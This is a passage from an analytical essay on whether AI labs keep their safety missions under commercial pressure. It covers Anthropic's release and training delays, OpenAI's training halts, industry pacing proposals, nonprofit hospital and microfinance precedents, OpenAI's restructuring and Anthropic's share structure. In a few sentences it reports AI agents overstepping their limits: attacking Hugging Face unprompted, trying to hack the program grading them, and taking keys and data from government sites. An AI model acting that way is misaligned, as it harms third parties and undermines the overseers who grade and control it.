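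Anthropic probably expected its delay in releasing a chatbot to cost a small fraction of what it did. In 2022 it was a small company that could not have served the 100 million weekly users ChatGPT had within a year of its launch, and few in the industry expected a chatbot to become so popular. In hindsight the delay looks extremely expensive, because some of those users might have become Anthropic's customers. It also gave the world only a few more months before OpenAI released a chatbot anyway.

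Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public in the same period. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff the company must move more conservatively than a small start-up because a mistake would do more harm to its reputation. Google, an ordinary company, therefore made much the same decision as Anthropic for a commercial reason. Anthropic had no famous brand to protect, which makes its explanation more believable, but the only evidence for its motive is its own account.

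Anthropic held models back again in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, Anthropic built stronger safeguards against hacking and gave access only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Amodei said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

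Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.6 billion. If an earlier release would have raised revenue by 10% for four months, the delay cost roughly $1.5 billion, though some of those sales may only have moved to later in the year.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If people had used its model to carry out a wave of computer break-ins, the result could have been lawsuits and regulation. Very large models are expensive to run, so a lab short of computing capacity might have had to ration access anyway. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is also very effective advertising. Still, a company that cared only about profit would probably have tried to release the model sooner with weaker safeguards, so the delay is fairly good evidence of a mission.

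The delay also seems to have been useful. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so people defending computer systems had several months with Mythos before a rival developer came close to it. A delay can therefore help even when a competitor is sure to catch up, as long as someone uses the time.

Delaying Mythos did not require Anthropic to stop using it in its own research. OpenAI also has stronger models than those it sells, according to the people who spoke to Mills. A company has a commercial reason not to sell a model it cannot control in its own tests, so withholding such a model is weaker evidence of commitment to caution than the delay of Mythos.

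Labs inside ordinary companies provide few comparable examples. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its engineers were struggling to make the model good enough. xAI released Grok 4 that July without the customary safety report and published one the next month. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a delay on the scale of Mythos. Some of the difference may be in what labs choose to announce, since a lab that recruits on its reputation for safety gains more from publicizing a delay.

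### Checking Amodei's claim

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. As evidence, he linked to his 21 October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The post listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said were costly to Anthropic and good for safety. They included the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. Five of the others are listed below, each with a commercial benefit it might have brought.

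| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political risk when regulation was unpopular | Rivals have to follow the same rules |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Customers whom rivals win over by pointing to the restrictions | Less risk of a ruinous disaster |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Several hundred million dollars in revenue, by Anthropic's account | Chinese labs find it harder to copy its models |
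| Supporting export controls on AI chips | A long quarrel with the head of Nvidia, the leading chip maker | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $48 billion at June's valuation | Goodwill |

The gift of stock is worth by far the most money, but it has little to do with pausing. The fund becomes richer when Anthropic grows, much as the foundation that owns Carlsberg does when Carlsberg sells more beer. The biological safeguards are better evidence because they cost sales every day and draw complaints from biologists with harmless questions.

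Calvin had drawn up his own list of nine items, most of which counted against Anthropic. Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropped its promise to pause. It had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that the new policy had to be flexible, but he conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the items better, including the bill. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

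Neither list shows how strongly the mission influences the company, because each man chose his own examples. If Anthropic faced 12 decisions in which caution was expensive and chose caution in nine, the mission is powerful. If it faced 200, the same nine decisions suggest that it usually chose profit. An outside evaluator with access to internal records could draw a random sample of past decisions and count how often Anthropic chose caution when it was expensive.

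Public evidence supports Amodei's claim about revenue better than his claim about the lead. Anthropic has turned away several kinds of business. It is known to have given up part of its lead three times in nearly six years, with the first Claude, with Mythos and, since November, with a delay in training, and these are too few to count as "many points".

### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. It suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part and show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine.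 He said Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading them.

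He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study, so nobody could have used the extra time well. Today's models offer plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the pause condition, this corresponds to an increase in δ, the amount by which a pause makes a lab's own model safer.

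Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, and it was the only step Anthropic took on its own. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law prevents such agreements. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is sensible policy, but it makes the plan a weak test of Anthropic's willingness to lose money.

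Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported the plan within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between competitors. But their support required no sacrifice, since a joint slowdown binds nobody until the others agree. Musk and Hassabis run labs inside ordinary companies, so willingness to slow down together does not set the mission-driven labs apart. Even a company that cared only about money might welcome a joint slowdown, because competing is so expensive.

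OpenAI made its own proposal in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman called on labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

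They also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than let people lose control of their future to it (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a strong promise, but OpenAI would have to judge for itself when control was at risk, just as it decides under its charter when a rival deserves its help.

If a limit applied only to perplexity, labs could still do more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make the model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Each lab also has an interest in a measure that leaves it room to grow.

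### Whether a joint slowdown protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading labs want to slow the race because they are ahead. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing they would require, and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered it. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

A rule that slows every lab can benefit the leader. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader is now. The leader keeps its advantage twice as long and can charge higher prices in the meantime.

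A limit on capability works against the leading lab, because that lab reaches it first. If the leader has to wait three months while it proves that its safeguards work, a rival three months behind catches up. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would also hold back the leader. During that period, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, but a lab that had trained only a weaker model would not have to wait. Critics therefore have a stronger case against compulsory tests and audits, which a rich lab can afford more easily than a poor one. But Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a small start-up.

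Anthropic's conduct over state laws gives the critics some support. After the backlash to the draft bill, Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mainly set a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with all three positions. These positions would expose Anthropic to stricter rules than the draft bill would have, so either the company changed its mind or public criticism made its earlier position too damaging to keep.

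A pause by every lab can lower the total risk whatever the labs' motives are, even if the leading lab stands to gain from it. The motives matter when outsiders decide who should write the rules, and they are a good reason not to leave that job to the labs.

### Stopping training

OpenAI stopped training its models twice in 2026, first in July after the attack on Hugging Face and again in late September. The second halt came hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found keys for developers at the Department of Education, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government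 sites* (Condon, 2026).

The halts are weak evidence that a mission made OpenAI stop training. The president did not force it to stop, since he said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. It faced angry lawmakers and possible lawsuits, and customers don't want agents that attack strangers. An airline that cares only about profit will also ground its planes after two near misses. The halts do show that a frontier lab can stop training and survive.

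On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic had seemed less likely to stop alone. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it would let in the evaluators on its own but do the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's policy no longer required a pause, and Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused this one. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

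Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models but kept existing ones on sale, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving over 100 technical employees to safety and security from the teams that make models more capable, after dozens of others had already moved. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

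Paying a hundred people $2 million a year costs about $23 million over six weeks, which is trivial by the company's standards. The larger cost is lost growth. If the next model would have added as much revenue each quarter as Anthropic gained in the third quarter, a six-week delay costs about $2.4 billion. In the earlier example, where a pause lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, only a lab with an M above $1.2 trillion should pay that much.

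Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research, but will be less than a month ahead by then. If so, a six-week delay could use up the entire lead. That would make the delay a bigger sacrifice and leave Anthropic less able to pause later, when the danger may be greater.

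Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The theft of a model would also harm shareholders. Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For a company worth roughly a trillion dollars, that is a gain of about $80 billion, many times the estimated cost.

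The share price is poor evidence about motive, though. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before and already recovered to about $91.50, so large moves were common. Investors may have been relieved because they had feared a longer pause. And when Amodei decided to wait, some time before he told the public, he could not have counted on such a reaction.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. A lab whose new computers arrived late could describe the wait as caution. METR, the nonprofit that began assessing Anthropic's practices in the autumn, could check the original schedule, but Karpf quotes one of its critics as saying that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

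As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

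The delay to Anthropic's research is even shorter than 14 days, because the research can continue with the previous model. How much progress Anthropic loses depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work.

| Waiting period | Progress lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Progress lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days | 7 days |
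| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

Häggström supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but at the 20% rate they would delay Anthropic by only 14 days. Anthropic does less alone than it wants the law to require, as the pause condition predicts for a lab with close rivals, because a legal requirement would slow those rivals too.

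Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but he has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company has borne the cost of a principle since February, and it gave up four months of general sales to release a model more safely. It has halted training without being forced to by an incident only once, in a delay that was still under way in early December. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety and security by January. If he does so while a rival is overtaking Anthropic, the decision will be much harder to explain as good business.

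## What happened to organizations that took commercial capital

Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, so it is too early to tell how public shareholders will affect its mission. Hospitals and microfinance lenders have taken commercial capital for decades, and OpenAI has changed its legal form twice to attract investors. If such capital weakens a mission, we would expect these organizations to have cut back on activities that served the mission but lost money.

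### How nonprofit hospitals responded to money

In 1990 California created a payment that rewarded hospitals for treating poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used it to compare 397 hospitals, 85 of them government-owned and the rest private nonprofits or for-profits. A hospital qualified only if poor patients accounted for at least 25% of its costs. It then received at least $240 a day for every patient on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A typical hospital just below the 25% threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients counted towards the threshold but brought no daily payment, so treating them still lost money.

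The nonprofits behaved much like the for-profits. Both took Medicaid patients from the public hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years. Both continued to avoid the uninsured, and the public hospitals' share of those patients rose from 38% to 48%. For every $100 of the new money, a nonprofit's net worth rose by $85 and a for-profit's by $100, a difference that could be due to chance. Both put most of the money into financial assets instead of better care. Public hospitals had little reason to compete for the money, because local governments cut their subsidies by about a dollar for each dollar the hospitals received.

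Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit managers, and that the ban on distributing profits did not make them less responsive to money. The second finding counts against Glaeser and Shleifer's assumption that nonprofit managers value profit less. If Duggan is right about both, these hospitals had little mission left for commercial capital to erode. But the test is a little unfair to the nonprofits, because a hospital that cared about the poor would also have admitted more Medicaid patients, and it could have been saving the money for charity care in later years. The nonprofits' avoidance of uninsured patients is harder to reconcile with concern for the poor.

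Malani, Philipson and David (2003), in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, viewed nonprofits more favorably after reviewing a wide range of American health care studies. They compared three explanations of how nonprofits behave: the people in charge care about the quantity or quality of care, doctors run the hospital as a cooperative to raise their own incomes, or limits on profit protect quality that patients cannot check.

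The third explanation predicts that patients will pay more for nonprofit care. Nonprofit nursing homes charged about 5% more in 1985, a difference that could have been chance, and no more in 1995. The cooperative theory predicts smaller medical staffs at nonprofits, but nonprofits employ more people. Malani and colleagues therefore weakly favored the altruism theory, but warned that the data were poor and that the theories often make the same predictions. How a hospital uses spare money seems a better test of altruism than the size of its workforce, so Duggan's result deserves more weight, at least for California in the 1990s.

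### Hospitals that became businesses

Hospital conversions are one way to test whether nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, examined 73,503 hospital stays by elderly Americans between 1984 and 1995, including stays at 133 hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. The risk of dying within a year was nine percentage points higher for patients who entered a hospital one or two years after its conversion than for similar patients who entered at least five years before it. The average risk across all the stays was 27%.

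The converted hospitals also cut staff and wages, and their profit margins rose. From the third year on, they rehired some staff, and in the main analysis deaths fell back to their earlier level. Hospitals that converted in the other direction had no such rise in deaths, so the disruption of changing owners probably doesn't explain the increase.

Whether a patient survives the months after a hospital stay is a good example of noncontractible quality, because the family can rarely tell whether better care would have changed the outcome. Deaths within 30 days, which are easier to blame on the hospital, rose by only three points, and that could have been chance. But the nine-point figure comes from only about 200 stays, and its margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 points.

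A later, larger study by Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar ones. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) reported that the conversions improved finances without affecting death rates or other measures of quality. The converting hospitals did not start treating a smaller proportion of poor patients either, according to Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

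Comparisons of this kind are difficult because hospitals usually convert when they are in financial trouble, which might affect patients even without a conversion. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, addressed this using state laws that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. Hospitals in states with stricter laws converted less often, and this difference was unrelated to the hospitals' own finances. The data covered 5,064 hospitals, of which 509 converted.

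Herpfer and colleagues found that for-profit ownership led hospitals to treat fewer emergency and Medicaid patients, employ fewer social workers and perform more of the profitable kinds of surgery. The size of these effects is doubtful, because one estimate implies that emergency spending fell by $55,000 per bed, when the average hospital spent about $40,000. The researchers suggest that the laws mainly affected hospitals in severe distress, where a change of owner would matter most.

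The cuts may also have had a cause unrelated to most people's values. A nonprofit hospital must provide services of this kind to keep its federal tax exemption, and after conversion it no longer has to. Some of what looked like devotion to a mission may therefore have been compliance with a tax rule. Charity law never set similar safety requirements for AI labs, so a lab's safety work had less outside support even while the lab was a nonprofit.

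### A charity that became a bank

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Compartamos, one of the best known, began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity funded by grants. According to CGAP (2007), a development group that had provided some of those grants, the charity set up a finance company with other investors to get commercial money and grow faster. The American government's aid agency gave $2 million to ACCION, a nonprofit that helps microfinance lenders, to support the project.

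By the end of 2006 the company had 616,000 borrowers. It listed on the stock market on 20 April 2007, and investors bought 30% of it. CGAP reported that they had tried to buy 13 times the number of shares on offer, and that the price rose 22% on the first day. According to the financial blogger Felix Salmon, they paid $450 million, which valued the whole company at about $1.5 billion. *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007) lists the owners at the time of the offering, and the last column values their stakes at the offering price.

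| Owner | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The original charity | 39.2% | $588 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | $356 million |
| ACCION's investment fund | 18.1% | $272 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $159 million |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | $128 million |

ACCION's stake was worth more than 130 times the entire American grant. Salmon wrote that the money came from poor borrowers, who paid more than 100% a year in interest. *Microloan Sharks*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, put the worldwide average for microlenders at 31%. Salmon added that buyers of the shares had paid 27 times Compartamos's yearly profit, which puts that profit at about $56 million, or $90 per borrower. Compartamos could have charged each customer roughly $90 a year less and still covered its costs.

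The offering divided people who worked in microfinance. Muhammad Yunus, whose Grameen Bank in Bangladesh had made microlending famous, saw Compartamos as the kind of moneylender he had set out to replace. Its supporters replied that high profits had allowed it to reach hundreds of thousands of people, and that private capital could help the industry reach millions more. CGAP thought the sale would help other microlenders raise money, but asked whether private investors had grown rich on aid. Salmon took CGAP's report to mean that the profits had come at the expense of the poor.

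Outside investors were only partly to blame, because the charity, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation together owned 68% of the company and could presumably have outvoted the other shareholders if they had wanted lower interest rates. But these three owners also gained from high rates, and could tell themselves that the profits would pay for good work elsewhere. The foundation that now owns about a quarter of OpenAI will face the same temptation.

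Compartamos's high interest rates also don't prove that it drifted from its mission. If it had charged its first few thousand customers equally high rates when it was a charity, investors would have made it bigger and richer without changing how it treated borrowers.

### What larger loans reveal

Economists have looked for drift across many lenders, usually by tracking average loan size. They reason that poorer people borrow less, so a lender whose loans are getting bigger may be moving away from poor borrowers. It has a financial reason to do so. If each borrower costs $60 a year to serve, the lender must charge 60% interest to cover this on a $100 loan but only 12% on a $500 loan.

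In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch studied 124 lenders in 49 countries. Those that lent to individuals tended to serve better-off customers as they grew, but this tendency was weaker among those that lent to groups. In *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), Bert D'Espallier and colleagues found that charities' average loan size grew after they became companies with shareholders. Both results fit the sceptical view, if loan size is a good measure of whom a lender serves.

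However, a larger average loan doesn't always mean that a lender serves fewer poor people. If a lender with 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $200 each adds 200 shopkeepers who owe $2,000 each, its average loan rises from $200 to $500, although it hasn't turned away any poor customers. The profits on the larger loans might pay for more small ones. Average loans also grow when a lender's first customers do well and come back to borrow more, which is what the charity hoped for. To tell drift from success, a researcher would need to know how many poor people each lender served, and on what terms, before and after it took investors' money.

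### How OpenAI changed its form

OpenAI's history is easier to follow than a microlender's, because each change in its structure came with a known sum of money. Most of the dates and figures below come from Ebrahim, and the figure for Musk's donations comes from OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

| Date | What changed | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit that will publish its findings and charge no royalties | Musk gives $38 million in the first years |
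| 2019 | It creates a subsidiary that can pay investors a capped profit | Microsoft invests $1 billion, and more than $13 billion by 2024 |
| Late 2024 | It accepts money on the condition that it restructures | $6.6 billion |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a PBC without profit caps | Microsoft holds 27% and the OpenAI Foundation 26% |
| December 2025 | SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completes an investment | $41 billion |

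OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding deal in late 2024 is unusually direct evidence that capital can change an organization, because the investors wrote their demand into the contract. If OpenAI had not become a more ordinary company, in which investors could own shares with no cap on their profits, the money would have turned into debt.

Removing the caps was worth a great deal to OpenAI's investors. At a valuation of $500 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion, already more than it could have collected under the old cap, and it can now gain from any further growth. Investors therefore no longer have the reason to prefer safer choices that the cap gave them.

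Ebrahim argues that California has protected charities better in the past. When the health insurer Health Net gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because its charity no longer had a claim to all of its profits. OpenAI had been promising investors a share of them since 2019.

### Whether the mission needed the money

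The legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray argue that OpenAI has drifted. Their paper, summarized in the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, traces how OpenAI added safeguards at each stage and how a few large funders and the need for capital then weakened them. They see the 2025 conversion as "little more than a structural exercise" that moved the mission out of the company and into a foundation. Andhov says the foundation has no direct control over the business, but this is an overstatement because the foundation appoints the company's board.

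Their best argument is that the foundation has set aside large sums for causes such as curing diseases, while OpenAI's purpose was about how people develop and share AI. A grant for cancer research does not make a model safer. Malani and colleagues discuss a similar question that Milton Friedman raised in 1970. He asked why an altruist would run a nonprofit when she could run an ordinary business and use the profits to buy what the needy lack. One answer is that she cannot safely buy something whose quality she cannot judge. Safe AI fits that description well, so the foundation cannot easily make up for a careless company by spending money elsewhere.

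OpenAI answers that it could not have pursued its mission without investors. Its lawyers told a court in 2026 that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The amounts involved support its claim that it needed investors, since SoftBank's investment alone was more than 1,000 times what Musk gave, and it is hard to imagine donors replacing it.

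But a lab needs that much money only if its mission requires it to be at the frontier, and whether that makes the world safer depends on what else the money changes. Suppose OpenAI would have a 1% chance of winning the race on donations and a 30% chance with commercial capital. Its own risk of causing a disaster if it wins is 10% on donations, and its rivals' risk is 20%. If it relies on donations, the total risk is 19.9%. If it takes the capital, the total is one of the following:

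| | OpenAI stays as careful as before (10%) | Investors make it less careful (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't react (20%) | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Rivals hurry to keep up (24%) | 19.8% | 21.6% |

Taking the money lowers the total risk in three of the four cases, though only barely when rivals speed up. OpenAI's argument therefore holds if OpenAI becomes moderately less cautious or if its rivals react moderately, but not if both happen. Supporting the argument requires evidence about both OpenAI's caution and its rivals' reactions, and OpenAI's need for computing power is not evidence about either.

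### A lawsuit that left the question open

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves from a charity he had funded. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that nobody had promised him the company would remain a nonprofit forever.

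On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury took less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

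The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so neither side can cite the verdict as an answer to Andhov and Murray. The verdict does suggest that donors are poorly placed to protect a mission, because organizations drift from their missions gradually, and the deadline for suing may pass before a donor is sure it has happened.

### What OpenAI does differently

OpenAI's mission statement is a poor guide to when its behaviour changed. OpenAI had been raising money from investors for five years before it removed "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, along with the claim that it did not need to make a financial return. If investors changed OpenAI, the effect should be visible in what it publishes, what it sells and how it handles dangerous models.

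The clearest change is in openness. OpenAI set out to give its findings away, and it now makes its money by selling access to models. Investors who expect a return would want this change. However, a lab that came to think its findings were dangerous would also stop publishing them, so secrecy could be a sensible adaptation to more powerful AI. Charging customers could be a sensible adaptation too, if the revenue pays for work that serves the mission. Removing the profit caps is harder to defend this way, because it mainly changed who receives the gains. OpenAI's best defence is that investors would not have provided the money otherwise.

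Andhov and Murray also point to OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the US Department of War. This is new conduct, but working for the military is not in itself drift. OpenAI's mission statement does not rule it out, and Anthropic was also willing to work for the department as long as it could exclude two uses. OpenAI would have drifted if it had agreed to uses that its founders would have considered harmful to humanity, so the terms of the agreement matter more than its existence.

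The evidence on safety is mixed. Ebrahim cites a report that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team, though the staff may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company. However, OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, long after it had taken commercial capital, but it had commercial reasons for doing so. Before 2019 it had no models that were both as dangerous and as valuable, so nobody knows whether the original nonprofit would have stopped sooner or for longer.

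Investors have changed OpenAI's structure, its openness and how it divides its profits. It is still unknown whether they have made it less willing to pause.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

A hospital that spends more time on each patient may lose money, but it doesn't put patients in the next town at risk. If it loses business to a careless competitor, the harm is limited to that competitor's patients. The harm from losing ground to a rival, Δ(R − r) in the pause condition, is therefore close to zero for a hospital, but for a lab it can determine whether the condition holds.

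Others can also repair the damage from a hospital's drift more easily than the damage from an AI lab's. Herpfer and colleagues found that when a converted hospital treated fewer emergency patients, nearby nonprofit hospitals treated more. This burdened those hospitals, but the patients still received care. If a lab releases a dangerous model, other labs cannot make up for it by testing their own models more thoroughly.

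Losing its mission does not always make a lab more dangerous. One reason a lab that cares about safety might skip tests is to keep reckless rivals from winning, and it loses that reason if it stops caring. By contrast, a hospital that stops caring about the poor will treat them worse or not at all.

Hospitals and OpenAI also converted in different circumstances. Many hospitals converted as a last resort before closing, and new owners cut staff to restore profits. OpenAI converted when investors were eager to give it money, so it had less need to save on safety researchers. It was under more pressure to grow, and a lab can grow quickly while employing many safety staff whose advice it ignores. Counting safety staff would therefore reveal less about a lab than counting nurses does about a hospital.

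Finally, hospitals get regular feedback. Picone and colleagues think the new owners may have rehired staff because they noticed that more patients were dying. A lab that cuts its testing could go years without an accident, conclude that the tests were unnecessary, and learn that it was wrong only when a model causes a disaster.

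## Whether ownership rules can hold a lab to its mission

If commercial capital can change an organization, its founders might try to raise money without giving up control. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this. Investors have bought large stakes in each company but do not choose a majority of either board. Whether this arrangement protects a safety mission depends on who could order a pause, who could overrule the order, and what each would lose.

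### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic divided its stock into classes that separate voting rights from economic rights. The table also draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
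| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders a majority on almost everything shareholders decide, except the election of the trust's directors. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting that majority. The seven founders' financial stake is much smaller, at roughly 10% of the company, or about 240 million Class A shares each. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they could give away nearly all of their Class A shares and still control the vote.

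The founders can lose their majority in two ways. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. And if no majority of the founders can agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. A disagreement among the founders, perhaps over a very expensive pause, would therefore leave the decision to public shareholders, at least on matters that come to a shareholder vote.

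Anthropic's public benefit fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. At the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), the shares were worth about $82 billion. Because they carry no votes, the gift commits money to good causes without giving anyone new power over how Anthropic builds its models.

The offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. Seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of Class N stock. The main terms of control apparently did not change between the October filing and the sale. On the day trading began, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described a 50.1% vote for the founders and a trust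 that appoints most of the board.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, serve one-year terms, and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic. In October the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organization. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. One of its first members was Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, but none of the four in October had made a career in that field. They would probably have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

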